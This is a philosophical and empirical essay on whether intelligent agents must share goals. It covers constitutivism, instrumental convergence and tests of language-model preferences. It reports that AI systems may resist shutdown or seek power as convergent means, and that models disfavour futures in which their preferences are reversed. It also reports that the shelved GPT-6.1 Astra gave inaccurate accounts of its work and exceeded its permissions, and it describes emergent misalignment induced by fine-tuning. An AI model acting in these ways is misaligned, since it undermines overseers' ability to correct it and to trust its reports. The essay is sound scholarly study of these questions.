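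Like a desire for familiarity, a desire for self-understanding doesn't determine what else an agent wants. A man who knows the coffee is stale can understand why he pours it away, and a burglar who knows he is a burglar can understand why he forces a window. Velleman accepts that we can't derive our whole moral code from the nature of agency, and claims only that it favours morality to some extent.

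The second step is also doubtful, because a system can know what it will do without wanting to know. A route-finder that has stored its plan can report the van's next turn in advance without having any desire for self-knowledge. Katsafanas objects that even if every action involves a desire for *some* self-knowledge, that desire need not give agents reason to seek more of it, as Velleman's argument requires. Someone can want to know about quantum physics, for example, and be satisfied with a popular book.

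### Holding oneself together

Christine Korsgaard holds that a movement is my action only if it comes from me as a whole, not just from an impulse inside me. A woman who wants both to go for a walk and to keep working can step back from these desires. To choose between them, she needs a principle, such as following the stronger desire or doing the honourable thing. Korsgaard argues that some principles unify a person more than others, and that only Kant's categorical imperative, which tells us to act only on principles we could will everyone to follow, unifies a person fully. She concludes that it governs every action, and that the core of ordinary morality follows from it.

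If so, a paperclip maker would be at best a defective agent. But Korsgaard has to allow for defective agents, because people often act badly, and she does so by saying that actions unify us to different degrees. A paperclip maker would need only enough unity to act, and it seems to have plenty, since nothing in it competes with the desire for paperclips. Korsgaard could answer that real unity requires reflecting on one's principles, but then she would have to show that nothing can plan and act without doing so.

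Katsafanas thinks Korsgaard and Velleman both start with a modest idea of action that most people accept and end with a richer one that they need for their conclusions. He compares this to defining driving as operating a vehicle while obeying the traffic laws. On that definition, every driver would have a reason to stop at red lights, but plenty of people drive without aiming to obey the law.

Katsafanas proposes, drawing partly on Nietzsche, that we always seek obstacles to overcome as well as the ends beyond them. He bases this on the nature of human drives, so it need not apply to a machine. The most cautious constitutivists claim only that acting commits us to taking the necessary means to our ends. That is much more plausible, but it does not specify what any agent's ends are.

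### The shmagent

In *Agency, shmagency*, Enoch (2006) objects to the whole strategy. Even if every agent must aim at unifying itself, someone could be happy to be a "shmagent", who is much like an agent but lacks this aim, and ask why he should be an agent instead. The rules of chess require a player to protect her king, but if the building is about to collapse, she should stop playing and leave. The rules give her reasons only if she has a reason to play, and Enoch thinks the aim of agency likewise gives someone reasons only if he has a reason to be an agent.

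Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, answers that a chess player can step outside the game to ask whether to keep playing, but anyone who asks whether to be an agent is already weighing reasons, which is what agents do. A shmagent who argues with us is therefore already acting as an agent. Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, doubts that this makes agency inescapable. He points out that he can leave his office only by doing something in it, such as pushing back his chair, but he can still leave. Similarly, people stop being agents every night when they fall asleep. He defends constitutivism by arguing that questions about one's reasons make sense only from an agent's point of view. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if nobody had a reason to be an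 agent.

These replies may show that the aim has authority over anyone who asks for reasons, but they don't show that every capable machine must have it. Ferrero uses "agency" to mean the ability to respond to reasons and exchange them with others, and he accepts that beings can be wholly indifferent to agency in this sense. A machine might plan its steel deliveries brilliantly without ever considering whether it had a reason to make paperclips, and refusing to call it an agent would not change how much steel it used.

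### Mud and radios

The argument from interpretation starts from how we find out what anybody wants. We can't see desires, so we look for beliefs and desires that together make sense of what someone does. Many combinations fit, as with the brother and sister who both took umbrellas. The philosopher Donald Davidson held that we can choose between them only by assuming that the person is largely rational and mostly believes what is true. Some philosophers add that we must also assume the person wants things it makes some sense to want. If they are right, we could never have grounds for saying that a creature wanted only senseless things.

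In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe imagines someone who says he wants a saucer of mud, but not *for* anything, and who cannot say what is desirable about it. Anscombe thought we could not understand him until he told us, perhaps by saying it was a symbol of something. Her requirement excludes few goals, since she thought good takes many forms and even "Evil be thou my good" could be intelligible with enough explanation. So even if she is right that agents must see something good in what they want, they need not all see the same good.

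We might also learn what the man wants without learning why. If he sold his watch to buy the saucer, kept the mud damp and turned down an offer of sand, we could predict much of what he would do next. The best explanation of his behavior would be that he wanted a saucer of mud, even if we found that baffling.

Warren Quinn, in *Putting Rationality in its Place* (1993), describes a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees that is off. The man doesn't want to hear music or news, and sees nothing good in a radio being on. Quinn argues that this disposition gives him no reason at all to turn radios on. Quinn is judging whether the behaviour is reasonable, and he assumes that somebody could behave this way. If the man found a radio unplugged and went looking for a socket, we could explain his search by his aim of turning the radio on. A machine could likewise be disposed to make paperclips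 while seeing nothing good in them.

The argument does support a weaker conclusion, that an agent's wants must last long enough, and fit together well enough, to explain more than one action. If a man wanted mud at noon, radios a minute later and the opposite of both a minute after that, his wants would not help us predict what he would do, and we would have little reason to say he had any. This requirement concerns only the form of an agent's wants, so lasting wants for mud or radios would meet it.

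### Means that most goals share

Agents with no common end may still look alike because they need the same means. Bostrom called something a convergent instrumental value if getting it would make an agent more likely to reach its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. Omohundro (2008) had already described several "drives" that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design, unless somebody deliberately counteracted them. The two lists overlap, and we can apply them to the machine that counts sand:

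| Means | Whose list | How it would help a sand-counter |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in existence | Both | It can go on counting |
| Keeping its goal | Both | It will still want to count tomorrow |
| Improving its own thinking | Both | It will find faster ways to count |
| Acquiring resources | Both | It can build more cameras and computers |
| Better technology | Bostrom | It can make sensors from less material |
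| Stating its goal as a utility function | Omohundro | It can compare plans consistently |
| Protecting its measure of success | Omohundro | A broken counter would mislead it |

tailcalled (2022), in *Instrumental convergence is what makes general intelligence possible*, argues that shared means also explain why there is such a thing as general intelligence. The argument starts from "no free lunch" theorems, which show that every method of solving problems does equally well on average over all possible tasks. For example, a program that does arithmetic correctly might score 10 on a ten-question test. If another test took away a point for each correct answer, it would score −10, for an average of 0. A program that left every answer blank would do just as well. In the real world, tasks that reward correct arithmetic are much more common than tasks that punish it. So a few abilities, such as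 calculating, searching and getting hold of resources, help with a great many tasks, and a general intelligence is possible because it can use them again and again.

A critic replied that general intelligence comes from the simplicity of the world, not from shared means. The critic argued that factoring large numbers and winning at Go have no steps in common, but that a program that tries simple explanations first would do better at both. tailcalled answered that people use different programs for those two tasks, and that both tasks still need computing power. The critic may be right that simple regularities explain why some methods work so widely, but this would explain why shared means exist, and they would still be part of the account of general intelligence.

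On either view, general intelligence depends on abilities that serve many ends, so it is less likely to depend on any one end. Arithmetic, for example, is useful both for checking a charity's books and for stealing from its account. tailcalled concludes that we shouldn't try to eliminate all power-seeking in AI systems, since a machine that could earn money would be useful. Another commenter accepts this but says that a machine may need a laboratory for its work without needing to take over the world, and that we could still try to limit how much power it seeks.

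### How far convergence goes

To test claims about "most goals", philosophers have asked what an agent would do if its goals were chosen at random. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that it would be biased towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires, and having more choices later. These biases can be small. For example, a machine might have to choose between A for certain, B for certain, and a coin toss between C and D. If its utility for each of the four outcomes is drawn at random between 0 and 1, the toss is the best option about 29% of the time, and A and B about 35% each, because the average of two random numbers is less likely to be very high than a single one.

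A preference for survival is less general than Omohundro and Bostrom expected. Suppose a machine can either switch itself off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If every ranking of the four outcomes is equally likely, it stays on 75% of the time. But if it can choose among three successors before switching itself off, each option offers three outcomes, and it stays on only half the time. So it favored staying on in the first case because that gave it more choices, not because it valued survival. Gallow thinks the biases he finds give at most weak support to Bostrom's view that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

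Tarsney gives power a larger role in what agents choose. He treats power as the range of results an agent could bring about, including gambles, and proves two main things about agents with random goals. First, if one position allows everything that another does and more, such an agent is more likely to choose it than the other. Second, if that position also lets the agent make any outcome it likes slightly more probable, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and would even take some small risk to get it.

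This account is more favourable to survival. A machine that stays on can usually do nothing, which leaves the world much as it would be if the machine had been destroyed, so staying on adds options without removing any. Similarly, an agent that learns something without giving anything up can ignore it. Gallow objects that some definitions of power make power useful by definition. Tarsney replies that his results are simple but still informative, since they imply that agents would give something up or take risks to gain power.

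In practice, however, most choices open some options and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict which one agents with random goals are more likely to choose. Suppose a lottery will send a machine to one of ten cities, and the machine may either remove one city from the draw or add two extra tickets for one city. An easily pleased machine that dislikes only one city would remove that city, while a hard-to-please machine that likes only one would add tickets for it.

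| Machine | Chance of a city it likes if it strikes one off | Chance if it adds two tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes only one city | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Likes only one city | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The first machine should strike off the city it dislikes, and the second should add tickets for the one it likes. No ranking of the two options by power would predict both choices. Which choice is more common depends on whether machines are mostly easy or hard to please.

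The problem shrinks as the power available to an agent grows. A machine that could bring about any outcome could choose the one it ranks highest, so nearly every goal gives some reason to want that much power. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to predict more about an AI with a good chance of near-total power than about one among many rivals, which may prefer to avoid a risky struggle. Convergence will also predict less about an AI that dislikes the act of seeking power, whatever it leads to.

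Even an agent that wants power may not want it very much. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that a state can seek power without trying to destroy every other state, because it may also care a little about the people who live in them. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* adds that Bostrom's argument depends on what "promoting" a goal means, and that neither of the two accounts the paper examines supports its frightening conclusion.

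These proofs use random goals to represent our ignorance of what an agent wants, not how often builders will produce each kind of agent. Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals.

Even if agents agreed completely on means, they could still have different ends. For example, a machine built to count the grains of sand on Boracay once would have no further use for its computers after it was sure of the total.

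### How to tell whether a system has a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. We can use physics, as we do for a falling stone. We can assume that it will work as it was designed to, as we do for an alarm clock. Or we can take what Dennett called the *intentional stance*, which means working out what beliefs and desires it ought to have and expecting it to act sensibly on them. Few people could predict a chess program's next move from its circuits, but a good player can often predict it by assuming that the program wants to win. Dennett held that a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way really does have beliefs and desires, and that each one need not correspond to a separate object inside it.

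*Measuring Goal-Directedness*, by Matt MacDermott and colleagues (2024), proposes measuring how strongly a system pursues a goal by how much better we can predict its choices if we suppose it has that goal, allowing for some error, than if we guess at random. For example, a mouse reaches a fork where the cheese is equally often on the left and the right. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, supposing that it wants cheese improves our predictions by 1 bit per choice. If it goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the gain is 0.28 bits, and if it turns at random, the gain is 0.

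A mouse that always turns left would also score 0 for cheese, but it would score a full bit for the goal of being on the left. To deal with such cases, Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed in *Agents and Devices* (2018) comparing the explanation that a system pursues a goal with the explanation that it follows a fixed rule. The rule "turn left" is enough to explain the mouse's behaviour. If we blocked the left-hand path and the mouse found another way to the same place, the goal would become the better explanation. Measures like these help us decide whether a system pursues something, but a mouse that works hard to reach gravel could score as highly as one that works hard to reach cheese.

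### Agents with no goals of their own

A system can be able to reach goals without having any. If a programmer changes a chess program so that a win, a draw and a loss have the same value, every move has the same expected utility, and the program has no basis for preferring one move to another. Its search could still find a checkmate in three, and it would play well again if the programmer restored the old values. Tarsney excludes agents that are indifferent between all outcomes from his proofs because they have, in effect, no final goals.

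More useful systems pursue whatever goal somebody gives them. The van's route-finder does this with destinations. A program can also do it by taking a user's request, getting a plan from a language model, carrying it out and adjusting it as results come in. *The word agent is ambiguous* distinguishes whom an agent works for from how much it does without instructions. A solicitor may have complete freedom in selling a house and still be acting for her client, and an AI system might have the same freedom without any aims besides its user's.

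Saying that such a system has a single terminal value, to do what people ask, would not help us predict anything about it. A machine that valued fulfilling as many requests as possible would have a reason to persuade people to ask for easy things. The route-finder never tries to get people to choose easier destinations, and it does nothing when nobody enters a destination.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) proves that, in a certain class of environments, if an agent can pursue many different goals that take several steps, its choices must contain an approximate model of how its actions change the world. The model must become more accurate as the agent becomes more reliable or its goals become longer. The paper also shows how to extract the model by giving the agent either-or goals and observing which of the two it pursues.

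A simple version uses a lever that sometimes lights a lamp. We tell the agent that it will pull the lever ten times and must first bet on whether the lamp will light more than a certain number of times. If it bets that the lamp will light more than 6 times but not more than 7, it acts as though each pull has a chance of about 65% to 74% of lighting the lamp. With 100 pulls, a similar pair of bets narrows the range to about one percentage point. A capable agent has to get these bets roughly right, so we can infer the probability from its choices even if nobody programmed it to report one.

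The theorem implies that a very general agent must have something like beliefs about what its actions will do, but not that it must have a lasting desire of its own, because in these proofs the goals come from outside. It does not cover agents that look only one step ahead or that need to be good at only one task.

A predictor that imitates agents is a harder case. Given the opening of a letter from a general planning a siege, a good predictor may write a clever plan for taking the city, although it has no interest in the city. The intentional stance works well for the general in the letter but less well for the predictor, which would write the defenders' plan just as readily if the letter came from them. The predictor's training doesn't show that it wants to predict correctly either. A weather forecaster can learn from her errors without having any reason to move to the desert, where the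 weather is easier to predict.

Whether a system has goals also depends on what we count as the system. A predictor on its own may have no stable aim, but if somebody connects it to a bank account and keeps asking it what a ruthless trader would do next, the whole arrangement will pursue money. Similarly, a route-finder and the dispatcher who enters its destinations together form an agent whose goal is to supply hospitals. A system with no goals of its own can therefore still be dangerous while carrying out somebody's request. If a user tells it to deliver a parcel no matter what, it has the usual reasons to avoid being switched off until the parcel arrives.

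### Having some goal and keeping the same one

An agent has some aim by definition, but the aim need not last for its whole life. A man may want to play football at twenty and grow roses at fifty, and he is an agent at both ages. Each goal has to last long enough for him to act on it, for example by training for a match or pruning a bush.

Some lasting values also leave open most of what an agent will pursue. *Ah Motiva 2*, an essay on what we mean by values, gives the example of wanting a country to make its decisions by parliament. This is a preference for a way of settling questions, including ones nobody has thought of yet, and not for any particular law or budget. The essay argues that a value like this will lose control unless it can take in new ways of thinking, just as a parliament that cannot understand a powerful new technology will lose power to people who can. A mind might in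 this way keep one value while its other goals changed greatly. But another mind might prefer to settle every question by tossing a coin, so the example does not show that all minds must share a value.

In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author go further and deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals at all. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal does not neglect the means to any goal it has, because it may do everything the goal requires until the change, and afterwards it no longer has that goal.

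This argument seems wrong about some deliberate changes. If the chess program had typed the command to replace its goal, that would have been a mistake by the goal it had while deciding. The argument is more convincing when an agent's goal covers only the time during which the agent has that goal. A man who feels his interest in football fading has no reason to resist if he only wants to enjoy the matches while he cares about them, but he does have a reason if he wants his club to have one more loyal supporter in thirty years.

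## What tests of language models show

Language models are easier to experiment on than people. Researchers can ask a model the same question thousands of times, change a word, retrain the model and ask again. They can therefore test whether a model's choices fit one utility function, whether a single value explains those choices, and whether the model's values can change while its abilities stay the same.

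### Whether one utility function fits

In *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues described 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed pairs of these to 23 language models and asked each model to choose the outcome it preferred by answering "A" or "B". They asked about each pair several times, and in both orders because some models tend to answer "A" whichever outcome it stands for.

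They then gave each outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which allows for wavering, and looked for the numbers that best reproduced the model's choices under this formula:

P(*x* chosen over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference of 0 into a probability of one half and a large positive difference into a probability near 1. Suppose the kayak has an average utility of 0, the fall in poverty 1 and a cure for malaria 2, each with a variance of 0.5. The model should then choose the fall in poverty over the kayak 84% of the time, and the cure over the kayak 98% of the time. If it chose the kayak over the cure half the time, these utilities would describe its choices badly.

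The preferences of more capable models fitted a utility function more closely. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes formed a cycle (A over B, B over C and C over A), whereas choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples. In open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. The utilities of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, stayed much the same when the researchers translated the questions, added typing errors or relabelled the options.

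Other researchers are less sure that such tests measure something in the model. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked whether the cultural values that surveys find in language models belong to the models or come from the survey design, and found serious limitations in the survey methods.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of choices proves little, so they varied the outcomes themselves. Suppose a model would rather have a city clean up its river than build a stadium. It should also prefer a more thorough clean-up to the stadium. Ajayi and colleagues prepared seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most attractive, and set every version against 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. A model passes on one alternative only if it never chooses a better version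 less often than a worse one. These are the pass rates for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4:

| Model | Without reasoning first | With reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict, since a model fails if it chooses the fourth version in 10 of 20 trials and the fifth in 9. But seven different rates in random order would pass only once in 5,040 times, so even Nano's choices are far from random. The test is also lenient in one way, because a model that always picks the clean-up, however weak, passes even if it can't distinguish between the versions.

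Mini did better than the largest model, and Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence doesn't come from capability. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) tests what models choose to do, rather than which descriptions they say they prefer, and again finds more coherence in more capable models. Both results could be right, since capable models may rank very different outcomes more reliably without getting better at fine distinctions. Three models from one family are also not much evidence about a trend.

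Forced choices also hide cases in which a model has no preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" as well. When the models stated their preferences, these neutral answers made up between 48.2% and 100% of each model's answers. A test that accepts only "A" or "B" builds in the completeness that a utility function requires.

Mazeika and colleagues have a partial answer. They found that models often express indifference by answering "A" every time, and that counting those answers as a 50–50 split improves the fit. But an even split could also reflect a preferential gap, like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. A test like the extra dollar could help distinguish indifference from a gap. Gaps might also explain some of the failures that Ajayi and colleagues found, because a model that picks arbitrarily between things it can't compare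 will sometimes pick the better version of an option less often than the worse one.

A model's judgments about another person's preferences can also be inconsistent. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) asked models what a person would pay for various items. If a model estimates that a woman would pay $30 for a lamp and $50 for a chair, it should also estimate that she would pay up to $20 to swap the lamp for the chair. The answers did not fit a single utility function. This is a problem for programs that shop on people's behalf, but it is weak evidence about the models' own preferences.

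### Whether the preferences do anything

A model could rank outcomes consistently and still not act on the ranking. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first measured the rankings of seven models in the usual way, and the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices they had held back. Then they had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. They told a model that if its entry won, a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome. For one entry this was an outcome the model ranked high, and for the other it was one the model ranked low. A panel of other models judged the two entries without knowing which was which. Zhou and Ackerman ran similar contests with other differences in the instructions:

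| First entry | Second entry | Contests won by the first, leaving out ties |
|---|---|---|
| Pays for a high-ranked outcome | Pays for a low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Instructions urge the model to do well | No such urging | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Pays for something harmful | Pays for nothing | 40.5% |

The models wrote better when urged to, so they had room to improve, but promising an outcome they preferred made no reliable difference. Most of the outcomes were lives saved in different groups. Zhou and Ackerman found that a high-ranked outcome did no better than no outcome at all, which counts against the explanation that even a low-ranked group gave the models enough reason to try.

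The harmful causes did affect the writing, and Zhou and Ackerman had picked causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid. So a consequence can influence a model's work, but its place in the model's ranking didn't predict whether it would. We would have good reason to call these rankings aims if they helped explain what the models do elsewhere, but they didn't in these tasks.

### Whether failures point to a steady aim

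An agent that firmly pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by splitting a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from one another. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. A clock that is always 3 minutes fast has an average squared error of 9, all from bias. A clock that is 3 minutes fast half the time and 3 minutes slow the other half has the same error, all from variance. A third clock that is 1 minute fast half the time and 5 minutes fast the other half has an error of 13, with 9 from bias and 4 from variance, so its error-incoherence is 31%.

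Hägele and colleagues tested several models on tasks including science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety, repeating each task at least 30 times. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more their errors came from variance, meaning inconsistency between attempts. This is partly because hard questions take longer. But even on a single question, longer attempts were less consistent than shorter ones, although about as accurate. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than those of smaller ones on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy.

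This doesn't necessarily contradict Ajayi and colleagues, who found that models were more coherent with reasoning switched on than with it off. When Hägele and colleagues allowed models to reason more, most models' error-incoherence fell slightly too. An unusually long attempt may be a sign that the model is struggling. Averaging several attempts also reduced error-incoherence. If we averaged four independent readings of the third clock, the variance would fall from 4 to 1 and the error-incoherence to 10%, but the average would still be 3 minutes fast. A machine acting in the world often can't average its attempts, because it can't undo the first one.

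In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. In larger models, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned the right destination sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently. This is evidence against the idea that greater capability automatically makes a system pursue one goal single-mindedly.

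However, inconsistent mistakes don't tell us how many things a system values. A student guessing on a physics exam might give different answers on different days, though she wants to pass each time. The tasks' right answers also matched what the models' training was meant to reward. Hägele and colleagues worry that if developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias would come to dominate as models improve. A very capable model could then fail consistently.

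### Whether one value lies behind the choices

A utility function that fitted perfectly could still have many terms. For lives saved in a given country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted curves of this form:

U(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

Here *N* is the number of lives. If *a* is 1 for both Japan and the United States, and *b* is 2.3 higher for Japan, one Japanese life has the same utility as ten American lives. The measured rate for GPT-4o was roughly this. The model also ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. When asked directly, it may deny having such preferences.

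These rates fit poorly with the theory that a model values only what is familiar. GPT-4o's training text almost certainly has much more about Americans than about Pakistanis, so a learned preference for the familiar should have favoured American lives. Later training may have changed the order, but in that case something besides familiarity shaped the model's preferences.

Power does not seem to be the single value either. Mazeika and colleagues scored each outcome by how much power it would give an AI, and found that models moderately favoured non-coercive power. More capable models tended to disfavour coercive power. A model that valued only power should have favoured both kinds, unless it expected coercion to reduce its power in the end. The models also moderately favoured outcomes in which AIs like themselves would spread. The scores were rough, so even a model with only one of these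 values would not have matched them exactly, but neither value comes close to explaining all the models' choices.

Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, studied the values that Anthropic's Claude models express in ordinary use. They took 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for judgement more than facts. A Claude model then gave the values in the replies 3,307 different labels. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, professionalism in 22.9% and transparency in 17.4%. Three quarters of the labels each appeared less than 0.04% of the time. Many depended on the subject, such as "healthy boundaries" in advice about relationships and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events.

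The thousands of labels could reflect fewer terminal values, since clarity, thoroughness and even healthy boundaries might all be means to helping the user. Some of the variety also came from the users. In about a fifth of the conversations in which Claude supported a value the user had expressed, it expressed the same value itself.

Conflicts between Claude and its users are more informative. In 3.0% of conversations, Claude strongly resisted what the user wanted, often because the user was seeking harmful material. An assistant that valued only helping its user would not do this. Claude might still have the single value of helping everyone, including the people a hacker might harm. Testing that explanation would require finding out whether Claude also refuses when refusing helps nobody.

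In Huang and colleagues' study, people checked a sample of the labels and agreed with 98.8% of them. But the researchers warn that a Claude model might find helpfulness in Claude's replies too often, and that conversations alone can't fully reveal a model's underlying values.

### Whether values and skill change separately

Mazeika and colleagues deliberately changed the preferences of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, by retraining it. They had a larger model play a panel of six American citizens for each question and vote on pairs of outcomes. They then trained the small model to match the votes, and penalised any change in how it processed ordinary text. On new questions, its agreement with the panels rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, so at least 17% of its choices must have changed. They say the penalty preserved the model's performance, but they give no test scores from before and after.

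If the model's skills held up, the result supports the independence of values and capability, but only over a narrow range. The model moved from one set of fairly ordinary preferences to another, and it already agreed with the panels on nearly three quarters of the questions, whereas Bostrom's thesis covers almost any goal, including counting sand. The retraining also slightly weakened the link between the model's preferences and its answers. In open questions, it named its highest-utility option 30.0% of the time, down from 36.6%.

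Retraining can also change behavior that nobody meant to change. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers trained models to write insecure code. The models then gave misaligned answers to open questions about power, harm and society, though they could still refuse direct requests for harmful help. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. They have produced it in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports.

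One version of the experiment needed only a *rank-1 adapter*, which adjusts a table of the model's weights by multiplying two lists of numbers. In a table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, 8,000 new numbers can adjust all 16 million weights. An addition this small seems unlikely to erase much of what a model knows, but confirming this would require testing the model's skills.

In emergent misalignment, training a model in one kind of bad behaviour changes many of its other behaviours. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven. A model's internal activity on a question before retraining partly predicted how well it would behave on that question afterwards. The breadth of the effect might encourage someone who believes in a single fundamental value, but if retraining had simply reversed one value that governed everything,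 the change would probably have been more uniform. One cause can also change several behaviours that never served a single aim. Drinking too much may make a man ruder, more careless and more generous all at once, even though he wanted more than one thing when he was sober.

Separately trained models can also come to resemble each other. Mazeika and colleagues found that the more capable two models are, the more similar their utilities tend to be. They suspect that the cause is the text the models share. If more capable models learn that text more thoroughly, they would become more alike, even in the mistakes they pick up from it. Their similarity would then not show that intelligence leads them towards the right values. We should also expect this similarity if language models absorb values from human writing, as Heylighen holds.

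How the models value future money supports the shared-text explanation. The choices of more capable models fit a *hyperbolic* curve better, as people's do. On such a curve, the value of a sum that arrives in *n* months is divided by 1 + *kn*. If *k* is 0.2, $1,000 today is worth more than $1,100 in a month, which counts as only $917. But if both sums are a year further away, they count as $294 and $306, so the $1,100 is worth more. Someone who values money this way will prefer the $1,100 a year in advance, then switch to the $1,000 when it becomes available. It would be odd for intelligence alone to reproduce this human inconsistency.

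A better test would train equally capable models on very different texts and see whether they still came to agree. The agreement found so far is incomplete. *AI Revealed Preferences* finds that models differ in what they do when they can act freely. It cites Buchanan and Foster (2026), who found that every model they tested avoided financial risk, but to significantly different degrees.

Mazeika and colleagues found that models' liking for non-coercive power neither rose nor fell as capability increased. But more capable models gave lower utilities to futures in which their own preferences had reversed, though Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that present models actively resist retraining. These comparisons can't separate the effects of capability from those of training, since the more capable models may also have been trained differently in how to behave. To separate them, researchers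 would have to make one model more capable while leaving that training unchanged.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. Astra sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that Astra did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the article doesn't name.

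Astra had improved in another way. In NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, Jain says that it was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became hard. So a newer and more persistent model can behave worse in some respects, and good conduct does not always improve with ability. These reports give no scores, so we can't tell how much worse Astra was, and we can't estimate from one shelved model how often capable models turn out this way.

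The case also reveals little about what Astra wanted, if it wanted anything. It may have exceeded its permissions only to finish its task, as agents with many different goals might. Its persistence and its breach of permissions could even have the same source, since a model that keeps trying when a task is blocked has more reason to look for an unauthorised way to complete it. OpenAI could test this by training a version to stay within its permissions and checking whether it started giving up on hard tasks again.
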